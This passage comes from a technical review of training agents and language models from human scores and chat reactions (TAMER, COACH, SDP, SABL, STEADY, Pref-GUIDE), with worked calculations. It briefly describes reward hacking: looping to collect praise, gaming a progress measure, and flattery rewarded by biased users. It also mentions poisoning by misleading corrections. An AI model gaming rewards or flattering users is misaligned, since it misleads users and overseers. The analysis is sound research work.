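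If the hint lowers a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.1, the difference in log-probability is about −1.8, and training makes that token less likely. If it raises another token's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the difference is about +0.5, and training makes that token more likely. A hint can therefore single out the words that caused the problem, whereas a vote of −1 counts against the whole response. In their tests with OpenClaw, Wang and colleagues limited the difference to between −1 and 1 so that one extreme value could not dominate an update. They also applied the calculation to the four tokens to which the model had given the highest probability at each point, which proved essential.

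In the main experiment, three simulated users gave the assistant work based on school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework that didn't look machine-written, so she objected to bold text and numbered lists. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None stated these preferences in the first message of a session. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the assistant's first response to satisfy the user three times in a row, and averaged the results over five runs.

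| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints alone | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee, a memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Hints alone were slow, probably because many messages contain no correction, whereas every message can get a score. The combination was faster than either.

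The two memory systems store information from earlier conversations and add it to later prompts, without training the model. When each user had her own model, they did about as well on average as training on scores and hints together, and with the student they were clearly faster. Training did better only when the three users shared a model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the three preferences are related, so that learning one helps with the others. A simpler possible explanation is that the program updated the model after every 16 responses, which three users supply faster than one. The experiment didn't include two users who wanted opposite things from the same task, which would be common in a shared product.

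In this experiment, one language model played the users and a copy of the model in training acted as the judge, so no person gave a score. The results show that the method can learn simple preferences from clear complaints, but the experiment didn't test how well the judge would interpret real people, who may be vague, sarcastic or malicious. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison a model that learns directly from them, and that a model trained on one person's conversations may absorb that person's private information.

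### Learning from stored conversations

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use neither a score nor a judge in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. They add the user's whole next message to the prompt and make the same before-and-after comparison of token probabilities. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and complains. The words after "yes" become less likely once the complaint is in the prompt, so training discourages those words but doesn't affect the "yes".

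Researchers trained four models on 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, the score of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on a set of hard mathematics and coding questions fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

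The responses in these logs came from older OpenAI models, so the data was entirely off-policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the updates. The improvements suggest that on-policy data is less necessary when users say what was wrong, because the model can apply a comment such as "too long" to its own writing. It would learn much less from a bare rejection of another model's answer.

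Other results from stored chats are less encouraging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of a user's feedback, such as a wish for clarification, as well as whether it was favourable, helped on short test questions but not on longer and more complex ones. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains from users' own words on a fixed dataset, and predicts much larger ones from a model that keeps learning as people use it. Cursor's products are the clearest working examples of such continual learning, but they rely on reactions to code, which are easier to interpret than reactions in conversation.

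### How often the inferred score is wrong

The crudest way to infer a score is to look for keywords. In *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026) score words such as "incorrect" and "redo" as −1 and words such as "thanks" and "continue" as up to +1. They use the scores to adjust which of a user's stored preferences the assistant looks up, but don't change the language model itself.

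A user's complaint may concern a bad lookup or a bad answer, which creates a credit assignment problem. Hao and colleagues apply 90% of the score to the lookup if the assistant found no relevant preference, but only 20% if it found one, because the answer was then probably at fault. Without this adjustment, the numbers that represent each user grew far too large and drifted in the wrong direction. In tests with simulated users, the system completed about as many tasks as a strong competitor and required less effort from the user.

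Inferred scores are easiest to check when the same people also give explicit ones. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) used about 2,100 conversations that the participants had rated for satisfaction. They tested how often a program could pick the higher-rated of two conversations. Guessing would be right half the time. A language model given the full text was right 70.0% of the time. A program that used features such as pauses, repetition and changes of topic instead of the wording was right 68.2% of the time, and a combination of the two was right 80.2% of the time.

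Errors like these may average out over millions of reactions if they are random, but politeness is a systematic error that makes failures look like successes. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied how this affects a small language model that learns every night from its own work that day. The model shopped in a simulated online store, and a program selected attempts for the model to imitate. The model's exam score started at about 13 out of 100.

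In the first experiment, simulated users reacted plainly to each purchase. Models that learned from the true outcomes averaged 63 after two weeks. Those that learned from the users' stated verdicts, which the program always interpreted correctly, averaged 42. Those that judged their own work averaged 27 after a promising first week. The users never approved a failure, but their verdicts supplied at most seven lessons per run. Three of the five runs trained on these verdicts still scored between 54 and 61, while the other two barely improved.

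Kongsilp then made the simulated users behave more like real ones, who sometimes thank an assistant warmly for trying and then leave. A separate model had to infer success or failure from the users' words. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night, when the shopping model had learned from one to three polite farewells that followed failed attempts. It had mostly stopped buying anything, so its exam score fell to 3 or lower. The other two runs reached 55 and 57. Cursor's large batches should protect against a few misread messages, but not against a misreading that affects a large share of them.

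An improved version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0% of polite farewells and complaints for success, compared with 15.8% before, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. With this version, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. By day 60 they had declined to between 9 and 22, although their lessons were still mostly correct. Kongsilp thinks the lessons had become too scarce to maintain the skill.

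Interpreting users' reactions more accurately can't help when users don't know what the assistant did. In a customer-service test, the assistant handled airline bookings and shop orders for simulated customers who could see the conversation but not the company's database. The system that read their messages interpreted them correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were still failures, because the customers had thanked the assistant for work it had not done properly.

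## When scores are few: making limited feedback go further

Human scores can run short in three ways. The trainer may score only a few of the agent's steps, as in the Deep TAMER study. She may give a long rollout a single score, which leaves unclear which steps earned it. She also eventually stops scoring. In a TAMER experiment described in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trainers scored increasingly many steps early in training and then far fewer. Most remedies fill the gaps with information from another source, and each fails differently when that information is wrong.

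### One score for a long rollout

Suppose each of the 200 movements the robot arm makes in 20 seconds to fetch a cup is equally likely to help or hurt, independently of the others, and the trainer's score is the number of helpful movements minus the number of harmful ones. Rollouts in which the first movement helps then score 2 points more, on average, than rollouts in which it hurts. But the other 199 movements vary the total by a standard deviation of √199, or about 14 points, which makes a difference of 2 hard to detect.

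If a score covers *T* movements, the other movements add noise with a standard deviation of √(T − 1). The agent then needs about 9(T − 1) rollouts for the 2-point difference to be three times its standard error.

| Movements per score | Standard deviation from other movements | Rollouts needed | Scores needed | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.4 | 171 | 1,710 | 57 minutes |
| 50 | 7.0 | 441 | 1,764 | 2.5 hours |
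| 200 | 14.1 | 1,791 | 1,791 | 10 hours |

The same rollouts also provide evidence about all the other movements. In this simple case, scoring shorter segments barely reduces the number of judgements, but it greatly reduces how long the trainer must watch and the robot must run.

Much of the cost comes from treating every movement as a separate unknown. A reward model can do better by recognising that many steps are alike. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, train a model r̂ that predicts a reward for each step, and fit the sum of its predictions to the score *y* for the whole segment:

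L = (y − Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))²

Suppose that in one segment a walking robot is upright for 40 steps and on the ground for 10, and the segment gets a score of 40. In another segment it is upright for 10 steps and on the ground for 40, and the score is 10. The only values that fit both scores are 1 for an upright step and 0 for a step on the ground, so two scores are enough to value all 100 steps.

This works if the score really is a total. If a low score reflects only a cup dropped at the end, the model will wrongly attribute part of it to the harmless steps before the drop. A designer can check for this by looking at which steps the model rates lowest. If those steps are ordinary movements that usually come before a mistake, the trainer should score shorter segments.

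### Adding a task reward

If a program can compute a task reward, that reward can cover every step that nobody has scored. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, described human scores as informative but flawed, and task reward as flawless but uninformative. They called the combination of the two TAMER+RL.

They took two of the score models that people had trained in the Mountain Car experiment, a typical one and the best of the 19, and tried eight ways of using each to help Sarsa, which learns from task reward. Four worked well. Of the two worst, one gave Sarsa the predicted score as an extra input, and the other added TAMER's choice as an extra action.

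*Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Knox and Stone, 2011) tested the four successful methods again, on Mountain Car and on a second task, Cart Pole, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole on it. In the table, Ĥ is the predicted human score, *Q* is Sarsa's estimate of an action's value, and β sets how much the human scores count.

| Method | How it uses the scores | Mountain Car | Cart Pole |
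|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Picks the action with the highest Q + βĤ, but learns *Q* from task reward alone | Beat Sarsa and TAMER | Beat both |
| Control sharing | Takes TAMER's choice with probability β, and Sarsa's otherwise | Beat Sarsa and TAMER | Beat both |
| Q augmentation | Uses Q + βĤ both to pick actions and to learn | Beat Sarsa, and finished ahead of TAMER | Beat both, by less |
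| Reward shaping | Adds βĤ to the task reward | Beat Sarsa, and finished ahead of TAMER | No significant effect |

Reward shaping, the method earlier researchers had most often suggested, was the weakest of the four. The methods that did best influenced only which action the agent tried. Suppose a robot wrongly values the short corridor at 0.5 and the long one at 0.6, and the model predicts scores of +1 and −1 for them. With action biasing and β at 0.2, the robot compares 0.7 with 0.4 and takes the short corridor, where it collects the real task reward and corrects its estimate. Reward shaping instead makes the trainer's praise part of the estimate.

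Sarsa's initial values also matter. Designers often set them too high on purpose, so that an action's value falls once the agent tries it and the agent moves on to others. In Mountain Car, where the reward is −1 for each step, that means starting the values at 0. But pushing the agent towards the trainer's favourite action then makes that action look worse than the ones it hasn't tried. Nearly all the combinations did better when Knox and Stone started the values at about −120, roughly what a good policy earns from a bad starting point.

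Adding scores to the task reward can also change which behaviour is best, by creating a positive circuit, a loop that the agent can repeat to keep collecting reward. Suppose a robot starts at A, and the door is two steps away, past B. Reaching the door earns a task reward of 1, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9, walking straight there has a return of 0.9. If every step towards the door also earns a score of +1, walking straight there returns 1 + 0.9 × (1 + 1) = 2.8, but stepping to B and back for ever returns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3.

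Potential-based shaping avoids this by rating places instead of steps. The designer gives each state a potential, φ, that says how promising it is. For each move from state *s* to state *s′*, the program adds this bonus to the task reward:

γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Let the potential be 0 at A, 1 at B and 0 at the door, where the task ends. Moving from A to B earns a bonus of 0.9. Moving back brings a penalty of 1, or 0.9 after discounting, so the round trip earns nothing. Walking straight to the door earns 0.9 + 0.9 × (1 − 1) = 0.9, the same as without the bonus.

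The potentials cancel on longer routes too. The robot gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, leaving only −φ of the starting state. Every policy therefore gets the same total bonus, and the best policy remains the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that, under a few assumptions, a fixed bonus must have this form to guarantee that result.

One of the eight methods used the highest predicted score in each state as its potential. It kept the guarantee but lost most of what the trainers had taught, and had the least influence of the eight. Knox and Stone suspected that the trainers' scores showed which action was better in a given state but gave little information about which states were better, and a potential can express only that. The trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which doesn't use that information.

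Their reward-shaping method gradually reduced the bonus so that it wouldn't change which policy was best. The bonus shrank by 2% after each attempt at the hill, falling to half its original size after 34 attempts and 13% after 100. The trainer's influence faded in the same way in action biasing and control sharing. Eventually only the task reward counts, which assumes that it captures everything the trainer wants. If she has been praising a robot for handling cups gently and the task reward counts only deliveries, the gentleness will disappear as her influence fades.

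A fixed schedule also assumes that the trainer has finished before the fading begins. For trainers who come and go, Knox and Stone made the scores' influence grow in situations similar to those the trainer had recently scored and fade elsewhere. Action biasing and control sharing beat Sarsa in every comparison, whether the trainer began scoring at the start or after 20 to 25 attempts, but three runs per condition were too few to show statistical significance.

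### Letting a model replace the trainer

*GUIDE* deals with both unscored steps and the trainer's departure. The trainer moves a mouse over a scale while she watches, instead of pressing keys, so every step gets a score. The program shifts each score back in time by a fixed delay, two seconds in a bowling game and one second in the other tasks, and adds it to the task reward. While she scores, a second network learns to predict her scores. She leaves after ten minutes, and the network supplies the scores for ten more.

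Fifty people who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks served as trainers. In the two harder tasks, the agent searched for treasure or chased an opponent in a partly hidden maze. GUIDE had a success rate up to 30% higher than the same reinforcement learning algorithm with task reward alone, and matched that algorithm's performance in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, it also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

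GUIDE adds human scores directly to the task reward and uses a discount factor γ of 0.99, which could easily have led the agents to circle the maze collecting praise. The task reward probably prevented this, because agents lost 1 point for each step and earned 10 for finding the treasure. If human scores run from −1 to 1, constant praise can at most cancel the step penalty, so finding the treasure is still worthwhile. A task without a step penalty would not have this protection.

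There is less evidence that the substitute trainer helps than that the human scores do. The agents improved in the second ten minutes, but they were still receiving task reward, so the improvement doesn't show how much the predicted scores contributed. The researchers checked the predictions mainly by plotting them for rollouts the network hadn't seen. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reused the scores for another 50 minutes of training without a human, and found that trainers had often scored near-identical behaviour differently at different times, which makes their scores hard to predict.

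Any model that replaces a trainer also has to rate behaviour she never saw. Suppose she watches a robot arm carry a cup of coffee at up to 0.3 metres per second and gives higher scores the faster it goes. A linear model might learn to predict a score of three times the speed, which is 0.9 at the fastest speed she saw. After she leaves, the arm speeds up to 1 metre per second and spills the coffee, but the model predicts a score of 3.

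If predicted scores keep rising while task success stalls or falls, the network may be misjudging behaviour the trainer hasn't scored. GUIDE set aside one rollout in five to test its network, but those rollouts came from the same ten minutes as the rest, so they can't reveal this kind of error. The surest check is to have the trainer return and score a few minutes of the new behaviour. Saving part of her time for this is probably better than using all of it at the start.

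### Starting with behaviour known to be poor

A new reward model makes arbitrary predictions, so the trainer may spend her first scores teaching it that a robot twitching on the floor is not walking. Muslimani and Taylor's method, SDP (Sub-optimal Data Pre-training), teaches the model this before she arrives:

1. Collect 50,000 steps of random behaviour.
2. Label every step with the lowest possible reward, 0.
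3. Train the reward model on these labels.
4. Let the agent practise briefly using the same data, so that its behaviour changes.
5. Start asking for scores.

Without the fourth step, the trainer would be scoring the same kind of twitching that the model has already learned to rate at 0. In tests on a walking task, leaving out either the model's training or the practice made the final result worse.

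Muslimani and Taylor tested SDP with scores on three simulated robots. They compared it with Deep TAMER and with R-PEBBLE, which also learns a reward model from segment scores. These are the average final returns, out of a possible 1,000:

| Task | SDP | R-PEBBLE | Deep TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 931 | 363 | 33 |
| Cheetah-run | 863 | 522 | 31 |
| Quadruped-walk | 777 | 544 | 74 |

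With as few as 60 scores, SDP performed about as well as an algorithm that had access to the true task reward. Each score covered 50 steps, so 60 scores covered 3,000 steps, less than 1% of the agent's training. The competing methods had the same random data, which suggests that the gain came from how SDP used it.

A program, not a person, gave all of these scores by adding up the true task reward over each segment, which is exactly what the reward model assumes a score to be. The figure of 931 was therefore achieved with 60 perfect scores, and a person watching a two-second clip would be much less precise. Sixteen people did test SDP on two simpler tasks, where it also improved on the standard method, but they chose between pairs of clips instead of scoring them. The Deep TAMER result needs similar caution, because the researchers had to adapt the method to continuous movements and gave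 it scores from a fully trained agent's action values.

SDP assumes that the unlabelled behaviour is poor. Random behaviour usually is, and in these tasks its true reward was close to the 0 that SDP assigned. When the researchers gave SDP data from a fully trained agent and labelled that 0 too, it failed. Old logs from a real robot could cause a milder version of this problem, since a failed attempt to fetch a cup may include a good move towards the cup. The trainer would then have to praise that move many times before the agent stopped avoiding it. SDP limits the damage by replacing the zeros with the reward model's newer predictions as scores come in, and it performed worse when the researchers kept the zeros fixed.

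SDP also needs data from real behaviour. When Muslimani and Taylor trained the reward model to output 0 for random numbers instead of real steps, the agent did significantly worse, so SDP's advantage doesn't come only from starting with low predictions.

### Asking only when it helps

An agent can also save the trainer's time by choosing when to ask for help. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) proposes a rule for this called SPARQ. The agent tracks a measure of progress, such as the average return or the distance to the goal. It asks for help if progress has worsened by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. It then waits for a cooldown period before it can ask again, and stops asking once it has used up its allowed number of questions.

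The researchers suggest waiting one to two typical rollouts before deciding that learning has stalled. They adjust the cooldown until the rate of questions matches the budget.

They tested the rule on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program answering the questions.

| When the agent asked | Final success | Share of budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% |
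| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When SPARQ's rule applied | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ did as well as constant questioning with about half the help, but so did asking at random. The experiment shows that the agent didn't need constant help, but it doesn't show that SPARQ picked better moments to ask. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H say that SPARQ learned faster and more steadily than random questioning, but acknowledge that the task was too easy to separate the two. The program gave the arm the cube's coordinates, and the arm had to choose the coordinates to reach for, so the right answer was to repeat the input.

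The helper also told the arm which action to take, which is more informative than a score. The researchers link their reward formula to potential-based shaping, but the formula only adds the feedback and subtracts a penalty for each question. It doesn't make the feedback a difference between potentials, so the guarantee about the best policy doesn't apply.

SPARQ depends on a progress measure that falls when the agent needs help. If the measure counts cubes picked up, the arm can start crushing them without triggering a question. If learning stalls because the arm can't physically reach some cubes, the agent will use all its questions on a problem the trainer can't solve. The first failure shows up as long periods without questions in which a person watching would have objected, and the second as frequent questions with no improvement afterwards.

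Another approach is to choose which behaviour people score. The program trains several reward models from different random starting points and requests a score where their predictions differ most. If three models predict 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 for one clip and −1, 0 and 3 for another, it requests a score for the second. Designers use this method mainly to select preference pairs. The clips it selects may only be strange, like the unusual Tetris boards that trainers scored in Li and colleagues' study, rather than worth learning from. SDP's results with scores came from segments chosen at random, so good selection isn't always necessary.

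### What silence means

Even a diligent trainer leaves many steps unscored, and TAMER and COACH learn nothing from those steps. But the absence of a score can be informative. If a dog trainer gives treats for correct behaviour and ignores mistakes, the dog can learn from not getting a treat that it made a mistake.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied this habit with a virtual dog. Every two seconds a rat appeared from one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four edges. Participants could reward it, punish it or do nothing. In 227 training sessions with volunteers, the researchers found four habits:

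- In 125 sessions, the trainer usually rewarded correct moves and ignored mistakes.
- In 93, she usually responded to both.
- In 6, she usually punished mistakes and ignored correct moves.
- In 3, she rarely responded to anything.

Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), describes a trainer with three numbers. She misjudges a move with probability ε, stays silent about a move she thinks is right with probability μ₊, and stays silent about one she thinks is wrong with probability μ₋. The chances of silence are then

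P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose the trainer misjudges one move in ten (ε = 0.1), rewards nine in ten of the moves she thinks are right, and punishes only one in ten of those she thinks are wrong. She will then be silent after 18% of correct moves and 82% of wrong ones. A dog with no experience gives each of the four directions a 25% chance of being right, and one silence lowers the chance for the direction it has just tried to about 7%.

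| Trainer's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | Chance the move was right, after one silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 7% |
| Responds to both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 60% |

SABL needs these settings in advance, and Loftin and colleagues warn that the wrong ones can severely degrade learning. If the program assumes that this trainer mostly punishes, then after two silences following the same mistake, it will assign an 87% probability to the mistaken action being correct. The sign of this failure is that the agent becomes more committed to an error the longer the trainer ignores it.

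A second version, I-SABL, infers the trainer's habit during training. It relies on situations where explicit feedback has already made the right move fairly clear. If the trainer praised most of the correct moves there and said nothing about most of the wrong ones, silence elsewhere probably means "wrong". The program alternates between using its current guess about the right moves to estimate the habit and using that estimate to improve the guess. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin et al., 2014) reports user studies in which both algorithms learned this kind of task faster than methods that treat feedback as numbers.

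Inferring a trainer's habit is safer than assuming one, because habits differ between groups. Loftin and colleagues also ran 519 sessions with paid online workers. In 86% of these, the trainer usually responded to both correct and wrong moves, and in only 11% the trainer mostly gave rewards. Some of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, while the workers earned a bonus if their agent learned well, and either fact could explain the difference between volunteers and workers. The agent's appearance, whether dog, robot, snake or arrow, had little effect.

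Cederborg and colleagues got better results in Pac-Man by counting a teacher's silence as approval, but this is not a safe general rule. They suggest that silence may mean "acceptable" from one teacher, "wrong" from another and nothing from a third.

Silence is also ambiguous because the trainer may have looked away or left. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) mentions methods that allow for inattentive trainers, but SABL is not one of them. Suppose SABL gives a correct move a 99% probability of being right, is set up for a trainer who mostly rewards, and keeps learning after she leaves. Each unrewarded repetition counts as evidence against the move, and after three the probability falls to 51%. I-SABL would eventually revise its estimate of how she gives feedback, but it may lose some good behaviour first.

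A program can reduce this risk by ignoring silence unless it has recent evidence that the trainer is watching, such as a score in the last few seconds. Products that learn from their users often can't tell whether anyone is still there. Kongsilp's system for a shopping assistant therefore learns nothing from silence. It loses any information the silence might have carried, but a user who closes the window can't undo what the assistant has learned.

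## When the scores are noisy or inconsistent

Even a trainer who scores every step will get some wrong. Suppose she watches a robot arm carry cups of coffee across a kitchen and scores each trip "good" or "bad". More scores will make up for some of her mistakes but not others.

| Kind of error | Example | Effect of collecting more marks |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | She sometimes presses the wrong key | The slips average out |
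| Drift | She praises a slow carry in the first minute and criticises the same carry in the tenth | The average reflects a standard she no longer holds |
| Differences between trainers | A colleague who takes over from her is stricter | The average matches neither person's standard |
| Systematic error | She can't see coffee spilling down the far side of the cup, so she praises carries that spill it | The agent becomes surer of the wrong answer |

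### What random slips cost

Let *f* be the correct mark for a carry, either +1 or −1, and suppose the trainer flips a fraction ε of her marks at random. The average mark is then

(1 − ε)f + ε(−f) = (1 − 2ε)f

If she flips one mark in five, the average shrinks to 60% of its proper size. At ε = 0.5 it is zero.

The uncertainty in an average falls only with the square root of the number of marks, so the agent needs four times as many marks when the signal is half as strong. In general, if the trainer gives the wrong mark with probability ε, the agent needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many marks as it would from a perfect trainer.

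For example, suppose one way of gripping the cup leads to a good carry 60% of the time and a bad one otherwise. A perfect trainer's marks for this grip average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A single mark has a standard deviation of about 1, so it takes about 9 / 0.2² = 225 marks for the average to be three times its standard error.

| Marks flipped | Average mark | Marks needed | Compared with a perfect trainer |
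|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 225 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 352 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.12 | 625 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.08 | 1,406 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.04 | 5,625 | 25 times |

The rule is approximate, and it assumes that the marks would vary even without mistakes. They do here, because the same grip works only some of the time.

The experiments in *CANDERE-COACH* show the same pattern. A program gave good/bad marks to a Deep COACH agent that was learning to balance a pole on a cart, and flipped up to 40% of them. With unlimited marks, the agent still learned with 40% of them flipped, though slowly. With a limited number, its performance fell sharply and it eventually lost some of what it had learned.

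People don't usually make both kinds of mistake equally often. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when the two rates differ. They subtract both from 1:

J = 1 − (share of good actions marked "bad") − (share of bad actions marked "good")

A trainer who criticises 10% of good actions and praises 50% of bad ones has a J of 0.4, the same as one who flips 30% of all marks. In one analysis, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends up, as long as J is above zero. At zero the agent makes no progress, and below zero it learns to do the wrong thing. The researchers tested this on a small language model learning to write Python, using a program that marked the answers and added errors on purpose. The model improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative.

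Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of updates needed, whereas the rule above implies four times as many marks. The estimates differ because their analysis uses the average update, as if each update drew on unlimited marks. When a person can give only a few hundred marks, chance variation is the main problem, and the squared rule is the better guide.

### Why more scores don't cure systematic error

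Suppose one carry in ten is fast, and fast carries spill coffee where the trainer can't see it. She wrongly praises 90% of the fast carries but misjudges only 1% of the slow ones. Overall, about 10% of her marks are wrong. Based on the table above, that error rate should be easy to average out.

But ε is 0.9 for the fast carries, so 1 − 2ε is −0.8 and their average mark has the wrong sign. Ten times as many marks will make the agent more confident that it should carry coffee fast. Users' bias towards flattering answers has the same effect on a chatbot. Only information the trainer doesn't have can correct this, such as a second camera or a measurement of how much coffee is left in the cup.

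### How often people contradict themselves

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, had 90 online workers score 100 clips of a robot trying to press a green button, then score the same clips again in the same order. Each three-second clip showed one movement of the robot's arm. The clips came from six rollouts, three successful and three not. Nobody told the workers that the clips repeated, and three robotics researchers who tried the study beforehand hadn't noticed.

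Half the participants marked each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half gave it a score from 0 to 10. The last column of this table shows how often two answers would match if someone picked every answer at random.

| Type of score | Matched the first time round | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0–10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0–10, within one point | 58.2% | 26% |
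| 0–10, within two points | 77.7% | 40% |

People rarely gave exactly the same number twice on the 0–10 scale, but they usually came close. When scores within two points of each other counted as the same, the scale and good/bad marks did not differ significantly in consistency. The scale also took hardly any longer to use. The whole study took an average of 29 minutes 56 seconds with the scale and 29 minutes 22 seconds with good/bad marks.

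The agreement rate gives a rough estimate of ε. Two marks for the same clip match if both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate *a* is (1 − ε)² + ε². Rearranging this gives

(1 − 2ε)² = 2a − 1

When *a* is 0.763, ε is about 0.14, and the agent needs about 1.9 times (1 / 0.526) as many marks as it would from a perfectly consistent trainer. This estimate assumes that every changed answer is a random slip, and it doesn't count mistakes a person makes both times.

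Some of the changes were drift. For 74 of the 90 participants, the average score changed between the two halves by more than 0.5 on the 0–10 scale or 0.05 for good/bad marks. It rose for 48 of them. The count of 74 overstates the drift, because a typical participant changed about 24 of their 100 good/bad marks, and 24 random changes would shift the average by more than 0.05 about 30% of the time. In statistical tests on each person's scores, the change was significant for 15 of the 45 who gave good/bad marks and 27 of the 45 who used the scale.

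In MacGlashan and colleagues' virtual-dog study, people judged the same step differently depending on how the dog had behaved earlier. In Yu and colleagues' study, the robot behaved identically in both halves, so people's standards can drift even when the agent doesn't improve. Yu and colleagues suggest that participants may have scored more generously because the task was simple and they expected the robot to do well.

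The participants also differed from one another. On average, a person's good/bad marks differed significantly from those of 58% of the others in her group. For 0–10 scores, the figure was 84%. But the test compared how high people's scores were overall, not how they scored each clip. Two people who ranked every clip in the same order would still count as different if one scored more generously, which a program can correct for.

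Yu and colleagues then checked how well the scores tracked the quantities they are assumed to represent in three learning algorithms: the advantage in COACH, a rescaled action value in TAMER, and the ranking of actions in policy shaping. They had expected the 0–10 scores to do worse because they were inconsistent, but found no significant difference on any of the three, though with 45 people in each group they could have missed a small difference.

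### Finding the line between good and bad

A program that learns from 0–10 scores has to decide which of them are praise. A fixed rule, such as counting anything above 5 as "good", fails for a trainer who gives 6 to poor movements and 9 to decent ones. Yu and colleagues' filter, STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), finds a separate dividing line for each trainer:

1. Collect the trainer's first 20 scores. Put those above her average in a positive group and the rest in a negative group.
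2. When a new score arrives, try it in both groups and keep it in the one that leaves the two groups further apart.
3. Give the score a weight. It is above 1 if the score lies on the far side of its group's average from the other group, and below 1 if it lies on the near side.
4. If the score could plausibly belong to either group, move the lowest positive score to the negative group and the highest negative score to the positive group.
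5. Train the agent on the label, +1 or −1, multiplied by the weight.

Suppose a generous trainer's positive group contains 9, 9 and 10, and her negative group contains 5, 6 and 7. She now gives a 7. When one group lies above the other, STEADY measures the distance between them as the difference between their averages. Putting the 7 in the positive group gives averages of 8.75 and 6, which are 2.75 apart. Putting it in the negative group gives 9.33 and 6.25, which are 3.08 apart. The second distance is larger, so STEADY treats this 7 as criticism, but only mild criticism because it lies on the side of the negative group nearer the positive group. From a strict trainer who usually gives between 1 and 6, the same 7 would count as strong praise.

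Yu and colleagues trained a separate TAMER agent on each participant's scores and ran it ten times on the real robot. A run could earn between −50 and 14 points of task reward. Agents trained with STEADY averaged 4.22 points more than those trained on good/bad marks, 5.12 more than those trained on the raw scores with 5 subtracted, and 4.99 more than those trained with the fixed dividing line at 5.

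The scale seems to carry useful information that good/bad marks lose. However, the researchers developed STEADY using the same recordings they tested it on, and the agents learned from clips of another policy instead of from their own behaviour. STEADY also assumes that the early behaviour includes both good and bad actions. If a robot's first 20 movements are all good, STEADY will still label the lower-scored ones as bad.

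### Comparing scores given close together

Drift matters less if the program compares only scores that a trainer gave within a few seconds of each other. Suppose she scores a robot searching a maze on a scale from −1 to 1. In the first minute she gives 0.6 for exploring and 0.3 for standing still. By the ninth minute she expects more, so she gives 0.1 for exploring and −0.3 for standing still. A model fitted to the raw scores is trained to rate standing still in the first minute above exploring in the ninth. A program that compares only scores given close together would rank exploring above standing still, because exploring scored higher both times.

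Pref-GUIDE, which Ji and Chen developed to make better use of the scores from the GUIDE study, turns such comparisons into preference pairs. It takes a window of ten consecutive scores, which covers about five seconds, and compares all 45 possible pairs. If two scores differ by less than 0.1, which is 5% of the full range, the program records no preference. It then moves the window along, repeats the comparisons, and trains a reward model on the resulting pairs. Each score appears in many pairs, so the same ten minutes of human time produces far more training examples.

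This version, called Pref-GUIDE Individual, learns from one trainer. A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines feedback from all 50 people in the GUIDE study. It first trains a reward model for each person. All the models then vote on each pair of clips, which gives the pair a new label between 0 and 1 that shows how strongly they agree. A final reward model learns from these labels.

After the live scoring, the agents trained with these reward models for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in two maze games. Ji and Chen reported results for all 50 trainers and separately for the 15 who had done best on a set of cognitive tests.

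| Trainers | Pref-GUIDE Individual | Pref-GUIDE Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | Beat GUIDE in all three tasks | Best overall |
| All 50 | Slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt | Best overall |

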